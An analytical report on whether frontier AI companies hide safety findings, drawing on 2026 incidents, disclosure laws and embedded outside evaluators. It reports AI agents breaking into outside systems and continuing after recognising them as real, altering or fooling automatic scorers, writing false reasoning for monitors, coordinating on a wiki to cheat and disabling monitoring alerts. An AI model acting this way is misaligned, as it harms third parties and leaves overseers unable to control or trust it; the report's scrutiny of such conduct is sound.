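Delaying a paper can matter almost as much as refusing to publish it. A paper on a fault in a model, released six months late, may describe a model that most people have stopped using. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its safety promises because its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The delay broke a promise about timing, but it does not show that the report contained a result Google wanted to hide.

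### The warnings of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most advanced models, which were far more capable than anything on sale. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

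Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) describes two technical worries, one of which concerns reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, even when that means getting round safety restrictions. For example, if a model earns a point whenever a program it writes passes an automatic check, a weak model can only try to write a good program, but a stronger one may find a way to alter the check.

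The other worry is that one way of supervising models is becoming less reliable. Researchers read the step-by-step reasoning that models write out, but the most advanced systems now show less of it, and some have produced false reasoning that satisfies the people monitoring them. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* quotes one researcher as saying of models smarter than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

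Both companies replied. According to NDTV Profit, an Anthropic spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it, and that Anthropic was prepared to lose money by delaying one. It had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In an account of these published on November 18, it said it now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It also said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and had stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

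Neither company announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models only a week earlier, though these were not the unreleased systems that worried the staff.

The number of sources makes it likely that these worries are widespread, but it is less clear that they are evidence of steering. Some employees said that executives were out of touch with the risks and feared that they would choose profit over safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. That fear is about future decisions and doesn't describe any result that executives have already hidden. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the Axios report names none of these employees and includes no executive's answer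 to that particular charge.

The companies have also let their staff express worry in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to regulate the pace of AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Two days before the Axios report, Pachocki argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. A manager would have trouble disciplining a researcher for saying much the same as these leaders.

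A company that keeps a model off the market because its own tests showed it could be dangerous is shelving it in the sense used here, but for the opposite reason to AT&T or Kodak, since it gives up sales to avoid causing harm. It may still keep the test results to itself. Outsiders have an interest in those results even when they can't use the model, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The reports by Axios and by OpenAI leave out most of the details.

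### What departures can show

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He said this wasn't coordinated, and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people, resigned that year and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His team reportedly never received all the computing power OpenAI had promised. By October, Fortune (2024) had reported that staff were given only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

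If these accounts are right, OpenAI was doing less safety research than it had planned because people and computers were going elsewhere, which would be the simplest form of agenda selection. However, Kokotajlo's count is an estimate by a former employee who had himself left in protest. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI later hired replacements, or whether the people who left continued the same research elsewhere.

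A simple count of resignations can be misleading, as departures from Google DeepMind show. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who both worked on AGI safety there, left in the late summer of 2026, alarmed by the speed of AI development. Engels said that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Like Cunningham, he went to METR. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports no complaint from either of them about blocked findings. The essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* is about broken promises on military use. Its writer had sent a proposal to the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seen senior policy staff neglect it, and resigned when Google signed a deal with the Pentagon.

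People who publicly resign and accuse their employer of endangering the world would presumably mention a suppressed study if they knew of one. Most of them don't, which is modest evidence that such studies are rare. Some of them signed contracts like Kirsch's, which weakens this evidence.

### Has a company hidden a safety finding to protect a model?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a frontier AI company withholding a finding about the safety of its own model to protect the product, though a few episodes come close.

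The blocked comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 comes closest to meeting the four tests. If the sources are right, DeepMind's managers knew the result and decided against publishing it, which would meet the first two. The third, a threat to the business, is a reasonable inference. But this account rests on what unnamed people told one newspaper, and it isn't clear how far the blocked paper was about safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions only "weaker performance". On the fourth test, DeepMind could keep its own measurements private, but anyone could use both models and make similar ones, just as the asbestos companies could not stop other scientists from exposing mice to asbestos.

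Google's treatment of papers on "sensitive topics" in 2020 is better documented. The paper on how a language model could leak personal data still included that finding when it was published, but not the legal passage.

Gizmodo also mentions a November 2025 *New York Times* report that accused OpenAI of going ahead with an addictive chatbot design despite knowing it could endanger users' mental health. If true, this may be worse for users than a delayed paper. But the accusation is about a product decision. Knowingly selling a risky product and hiding a study often go together, as they did at DuPont, but the first doesn't prove the second.

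In an interview that the *Financial Times* published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company had "fudged" the test scores of its Llama 4 model. LeCun was in a position to know, but the scores measured the model's capabilities, and inflating them is closer to false advertising than to concealing a danger.

The draft paper and the managers' written reasons for refusing it would probably be enough to show whether Google steered its research in the Gemini episode. Both should exist if the paper went through the multi-stage approval that DeepMind's scientists described.

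## Do AI companies publish findings that hurt them?

Frontier AI companies suspected of steering their research can point to the unfavourable findings they have published about themselves. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI also reported that some models hid their mistakes from users, and it kept a new model off the market. A company that routinely buried bad results would have had good reason to bury these.

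### The companies' best evidence

Anthropic's disclosure is the hardest to attribute to anything but openness. The company tests how well its model, Claude, can break into simulated computer systems. In July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

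In the worst of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. It eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on anyway. Anthropic published this, and wrote that it and its partner could have caught the problem sooner by reading the records more thoroughly. The two organisations Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything, so it could probably have kept the incidents secret.

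The main example from OpenAI is its 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. In its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admitted that one of its teams had seen early signs in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. Its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were already leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what this behaviour meant. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. It calculated that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The admission led to unflattering coverage the same day, such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging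 Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has also published failures without pressure from a victim. On July 20, 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, it described an internal model that had failed in ways its existing tests did not catch, and said it had paused staff access to the model. On September 16 it released six more reports of model misconduct. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* lists models that hid mistakes from users and one that urged an agent to conceal its cheating. OpenAI's new head of alignment research, Kai Chen, told *Wired* that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

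Developers publish bad news about models on sale too, usually in system cards and similar safety documents. When OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it reported a "substantial decline" from the previous model in how much the new model's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

A system card is a seller's account of tests the seller chose. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of its safety tests comparable to the FDA's list of drug trials, so readers can't tell how many tests a card leaves out. An honest card can also be incomplete, because the company may not yet have looked for a problem. When Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5, which included results on the model's hacking ability, at least one of the three break-ins had already happened. The earliest was in April,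 and Anthropic did not start looking until July 23.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be the strongest evidence that managers at AI companies act on unwelcome findings. A company gives up little by publishing a worrying test result if it sells the model anyway. But OpenAI has released few details of what it found.

### Who spoke first

A company that publishes a damaging finding only after someone else has disclosed it may just be admitting what it can no longer hide. The table therefore compares the dates of the main disclosures of 2026.

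| Incident | Company knew | Told those affected | Told the public | Spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | Early signs in late May; own role on July 20 | By July 21 | July 21 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| Break-ins at three organisations, from April (Anthropic) | July 23–24 | From July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Takeover of a German wiki, from late May (OpenAI) | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters | No date given | September 5 | Researchers and Reuters, September 4 |
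| Break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 19 (OpenAI) | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Six cases of misconduct, the earliest from October 2025 (OpenAI) | No dates given | No outside victim named | September 16 | OpenAI |

Outsiders were also the first to disclose two other incidents. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public software library, only after others had revealed it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) credits Bloomberg with revealing that a private online group had been using Mythos without permission. The Mythos incident was a security lapse, and Anthropic may not have known about it before the press did.

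So outsiders spoke first in five of seven episodes, but for different reasons. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow because it didn't know it was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" without naming a culprit. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, draws on a talk by OpenAI staff. It reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public within a day or so. It deserves credit for the speed, but Hugging Face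 was already reconstructing the attack and might well have traced it to OpenAI.

The wiki incident is the most damaging case for OpenAI. Its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant site for German programmers, and used it to swap tips on cheating in their tasks, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. Outside researchers discovered this in August from what the agents had written on the site. Reuters then reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged the episode and said its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

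OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. This explanation has some merit, since nobody had broken into anything. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that the agents had been doing harmless web searches. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, had been told to hack something. The wiki therefore showed that agents would organise themselves to cheat even on ordinary work, which other developers and OpenAI's customers had reason to want to know.

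By the four tests for suppression, the wiki episode and the blocked Gemini paper are the closest cases to a hidden safety finding at a frontier company. If Reuters is right, OpenAI officials knew about the wiki, though the company has not said when they found out. Mowshowitz thinks the company knew even before the Hugging Face attack, because visitors from OpenAI's network addresses looked at the wiki just before the activity stopped. That is weak evidence that managers knew, since an engineer could have seen the pages and stopped the agents without telling anyone senior. On the decision and the motive, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. As for keeping outsiders ignorant, Representative Pat Ryan says that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about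 similar cases, and that it refused to answer. But anyone could read the wiki, which is how the researchers found out.

The Medicare case is better documented because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of past runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an inbox for security tips from the public. By one count, this was 84 days after the break-in, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days without telling the agency.

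OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Facts do take time to establish. In its first statement on Hugging Face (OpenAI (2026)), a day after it discovered its own role, OpenAI wrote that the models had been after the test's solutions. The safety research groups METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. But Services Australia could have started closing the hole without knowing the agent's motive. Some of the later delay was the agency's fault, since staff checked the inbox only once a day. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, and by then officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

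The six cases OpenAI published on September 16 apparently didn't include the Medicare break-in. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's new disclosure rules put cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". This is sensible because announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it invites other attackers, but it means the public hears soonest about the cases that harmed nobody. OpenAI also cautioned that the six did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its rules cover.

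### What the disclosures cost

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It locked away the internal model that had led the attack, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automated summary in an OECD incident database, reports that the company also temporarily halted training.

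Most of this damage came from the accidents rather than the announcements. A company whose agents had gained control of part of its research network would have had to stop and make repairs even if it had told no one. Judging a company's willingness to publish bad news requires looking only at the damage from the announcement itself, which usually comes from investigators and courts.

The Medicare email may have been the year's most damaging disclosure for the company that made it. Services Australia seems not to have noticed the break-in. OpenAI's email gave the Australian government evidence against the company, and a taskforce is now considering whether anyone committed a crime. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the case "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken". The government also has more reason to bring in the AI safety law it plans for 2027.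 OpenAI sent the email late and to a poorly chosen address, but nobody is known to have forced it to write. However, it wrote six days after Reuters exposed the wiki, when another discovery by outsiders would have been especially embarrassing.

The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to estimate. By Arrow's reasoning, a company without close rivals would lose only the extra money the new model would have earned. OpenAI probably lost more, because it has several rivals and customers who want the best model can switch to one of theirs. But OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models by late November, so customers did not wait long.

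### Is alarm a form of advertising?

Sceptics see this candour as advertising, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful. OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and went on to invite security teams to apply for access to those capabilities.

Alarm may also lead to rules that favor large companies, which David Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in two days, and the review that turned up the Medicare case covered billions. Small competitors might not be able to afford such reviews if governments required them of every developer. OpenAI says it is working on ways for developers to report such incidents to the American government, which gives it a chance to influence the rules.

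If publicity were the motive, companies would announce findings that make their models look formidable and keep quiet about those that only make the company look careless. OpenAI's choices fit this fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face took skill and was described as a "warning shot" for the world. The agents on the wiki had mostly left notes on an old website, and OpenAI said nothing about them until Reuters reported on them. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the silence was a very bad decision, accepts that the agents on the wiki showed no new abilities.

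Anthropic's disclosure doesn't fit the pattern. Claude had used basic techniques and found no complex weaknesses, and the cause was a badly configured test that nobody had checked. A customer would have learned mainly that Anthropic had not been reading its own records. The company did use the post to list ways its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, but it would have looked better still if it had published nothing.

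The companies' defenders reply that a company doesn't have to stop training to advertise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A pause is expensive, and OpenAI could have issued frightening statements without one. This is a good reply to the charge that the companies don't believe their own warnings, but a weaker defense of their openness, because a company has its own reasons to stop models that break into its network, whatever it tells the public. The desire for publicity seems to explain the tone of some of these announcements better than it explains the decision to make them.

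### Findings about ordinary use

Exxon's scientists found that ordinary use of the company's main product would heat the planet. The unpublished antidepressant trials tested whether the drugs worked. Changing how the products were made would not have solved either problem. The equivalent for an AI company would be evidence that its chatbot makes some users ill or dependent on it, or that it is worth less to business customers than they pay for it.

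Most of the 2026 incidents differ in that they happened in tests with the usual safeguards off, a fact OpenAI and Anthropic both used to reassure customers. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same test with ChatGPT's normal set-up. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both statements may well be true, but they also allow a company to publish an alarming finding without giving customers a reason to cancel.

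The decline in what Astra's reasoning reveals is an exception because it applies to a model people can buy. At the time, OpenAI was marketing Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to check, so this isn't a contradiction like Exxon's. But customers have less reason to believe that a model behaves better if it is harder to check, and far more people see the slogan than read the safety documents.

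OpenAI has published unflattering research on how its main product, ChatGPT, affects people in ordinary use. Its researchers had AI models search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done anything that might have caused it (OpenAI). The AI judges found problems about twice as often in those conversations. A company can act on such a result by improving the product, as a carmaker can after a crash test. But parents and regulators can't tell from a ratio how many people come away from ChatGPT worse off, and none of the incident disclosures of 2026 contains such a figure.

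Only the company can count these cases, and it may know a lot about them. For example, OpenAI's systems flagged a user who later carried out Canada's deadliest school shooting in nearly four decades, at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Altman apologised in an open letter in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), and OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for contacting the police. British Columbia is suing the company.

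## What has brought hidden findings into the open, and does it reach AI companies?

Drug companies, chemical makers and Meta all held findings that nobody outside could have produced. Outsiders eventually obtained those findings, or learned they existed, by seven main routes.

| Route | Example | Delay | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives | Bell's reasons for dropping the answering machine | Up to 59 years | A historian and files that somebody had kept |
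| Lawsuits | DuPont's 1961 liver study | At least 37 years | Injured people and a persistent lawyer |
| | Meta's Project Mercury | About 5 years | Thousands of plaintiffs |
| Duty to report hazards | Birth defects among DuPont workers' babies | About 20 years | A private lawsuit that exposed the breach |
| Journalists | Exxon's early climate memos | More than 30 years | Old documents and former staff |
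| | OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | About 3 months | Outside researchers and unnamed employees |
| Whistleblowers | Meta's 2019 surveys of teenagers | 2 years | One employee willing to leak them |
| Public registers | 22 unpublished antidepressant trials | Years | Patience with the FDA's files |
| Outside auditors | Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | About 6 weeks | The company's permission |

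The delays aren't strictly comparable, because the table can only include secrets that came out. But the quick routes mostly needed help from someone inside the company, and routes that didn't need it usually took decades.

Archives are no use yet for studying AI companies. OpenAI was founded only in 2015, and a private company decides whether historians may read its files. Journalists have better access to AI companies than they had to any of the older industries. However, they rely on unnamed employees, who can describe a paper the company refused to publish but seldom hand it over.

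### Lawsuits and subpoenas

In October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. He sued on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not proven attacks. Still, a state investigator got a total within weeks, without first having to find an injured client.

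The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

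OpenAI told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That is a reasonable objection, since Anthropic's models broke into real systems too. But Bonta also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, his lawyers can ask for the messages about the wiki and test that allegation.

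At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and its dangerous medical advice to adults. These cases are more likely to reveal research on ordinary use. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings", which has not yet been proven. Any of the suits could end like the states' case against Meta, in a settlement with audit reports that the public may never see.

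### Duties to report

American chemical companies must report evidence of a substantial risk, including their own test results, although DuPont's penalty for failing to do so was small compared with its sales. The new AI laws mostly require companies to report accidents.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect some staff who speak up |
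| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test the riskiest models, document the results, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Independent audits |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Proposed | Protect staff who report AI dangers |
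| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Partner with an outside auditor or evaluator |

Under SB 53, most kinds of "critical safety incident" require an injury or death. The main exception is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. By that definition, OpenAI probably did not have to report the wiki or the Medicare break-in. A case that comes closer to meeting it is from early October, when, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

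SB 53 covers some findings as well as accidents. The largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so the law wouldn't cover a study showing that a chatbot made teenagers depressed. The public can't read the reports because the law exempts them from public-records requests, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary. The law also forbids large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, which Exxon-style advertising might breach.

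The European rules go further. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also document how they tested the model and what they found, and show this to the office if it asks. This makes the office a little like the FDA, but it has to know what to ask for, whereas the FDA has a list of trials before the results come in. European officials also can't make a company's trade secrets public.

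### Staff who speak out

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account.

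Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but even if Balesni and Korbak are, SB 53 might not have helped them. The law forbids a developer to punish "covered" employees for disclosing a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk, or to prevent such disclosures by contract. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not conversations with outside evaluators or reporters.

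It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tom Cunningham, who thought OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy, would have been excluded both because he was an economist and because the law does not count job losses as a catastrophic risk. An older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government, but declining to publish a study is usually legal.

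The federal bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide and defines danger more broadly. It is also designed mainly for reports to the authorities and to managers. Most of what outsiders know about steering at AI companies came from people who talked to reporters, and neither measure would have protected them for doing so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

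In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". If the companies kept those promises, outsiders could find unwelcome results without waiting for a victim, a leak or a subpoena.

The main argument has been about who controls what evaluators publish. Within a week of the pledges, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep "full editorial control", to have no other significant business with the company, and to accept no payment that depended on their findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial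 control as late as October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies worried about trade secrets. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

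METR had already seen private Anthropic material earlier in 2026, when it reviewed part of a company report on whether Claude could become dangerous by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of that material, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the updated review. An evaluator can therefore improve what a company publishes, even when readers can't see all the evidence.

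OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
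- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though unreleased models are the ones that alarmed many employees in November. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms improve on the Saranac contract, which let the sponsors decide whether anyone else saw the mouse tumours, but the public still won't see everything.

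Apollo's terms on conversations with staff are more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that an unconfirmed claim exists. The disclosure theorem depends on buyers having that sort of knowledge, so the rule is better than it first looks.

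The assessors also can't talk freely to every OpenAI employee. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

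In the Meta case, an evaluator who could read only finished documents would not have known that figures were missing from the presentation Francesco Fogu complained about. Under terms like Apollo's, Fogu could have contacted the evaluators, but Meta would have known about the contact before he could discuss the missing figures with them.

OpenAI also chose the subjects. The first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, and none of the four covers job losses or ChatGPT's effects on its users' mental health. A company that chooses its auditors' questions can practise agenda selection even if their answers are independent. But models that attack other people's computers are an urgent problem, and these assessments are a pilot.

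Nobody can force either company to continue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, but the accord is voluntary. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but clearly falls short of Altman's September promise. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a company that dislikes its evaluators can stop inviting them.

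### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about facts that matter to them. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue Anthropic over a serious misstatement or omission in its prospectus without proving intent. For later statements, they must generally prove intent or recklessness. A company can usually stay silent without committing this kind of fraud, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an omission counts only if it makes something the company said misleading.

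On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei wrote that the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. If documents later showed that managers had released a model against their safety staff's advice, investors could quote that promise in court. Anthropic's lawyers would probably reply that it was too general for anyone to rely on.

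Securities law protects shareholders, so a harm counts only if it would matter to the value of the shares. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion, a hidden finding that would cost it $1 billion would amount to less than a tenth of one percent of its value, and a harm to many people could cost it less than that. New York's failed case against ExxonMobil shows how hard it can be to turn a dispute about research into a securities claim. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but leaks and lawsuits over harm did far more than their listings to reveal what they did with their research.

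Going public probably helps most by protecting staff. Since 2002 federal law has barred listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to the authorities, Congress or a supervisor. Unlike SB 53, it covers employees whatever their job. But employees now own shares whose price they can check every day, and non-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A researcher with an alarming result may think about how it would affect her savings.

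Ordinary shareholders have little power to demand openness, because the seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes. Four of the seven directors are elected by a trust that has no stake in the profits and is meant to protect the company's public mission.

### A register of safety studies

None of these measures would let an outsider learn that a company had started a study and abandoned it. Nobody seems to keep a public register of the safety studies that AI companies begin. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. That would expose false claims, but it would not reveal a study of something the company makes no claims about.

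Drug trials show what a register could record. The chatbot study here is invented.

| Entry | Drug trial | Chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the drug relieve depression better than a placebo? | Does daily use make lonely people lonelier? |
| Product | Drug and dose | The model on sale when the study starts |
| Participants | 300 adults with depression | 4,000 users, half of them asked to stop for four weeks |
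| Main measure | Score on a depression scale after six weeks | Score on a loneliness scale after four weeks |
| Dates | Start and expected finish | January 11 to February 8 |
| Changes | Dated, with reasons | February 1: stopped after 400 people, "design flawed" |
| Result | Due within a year | Due within six months, even if stopped |

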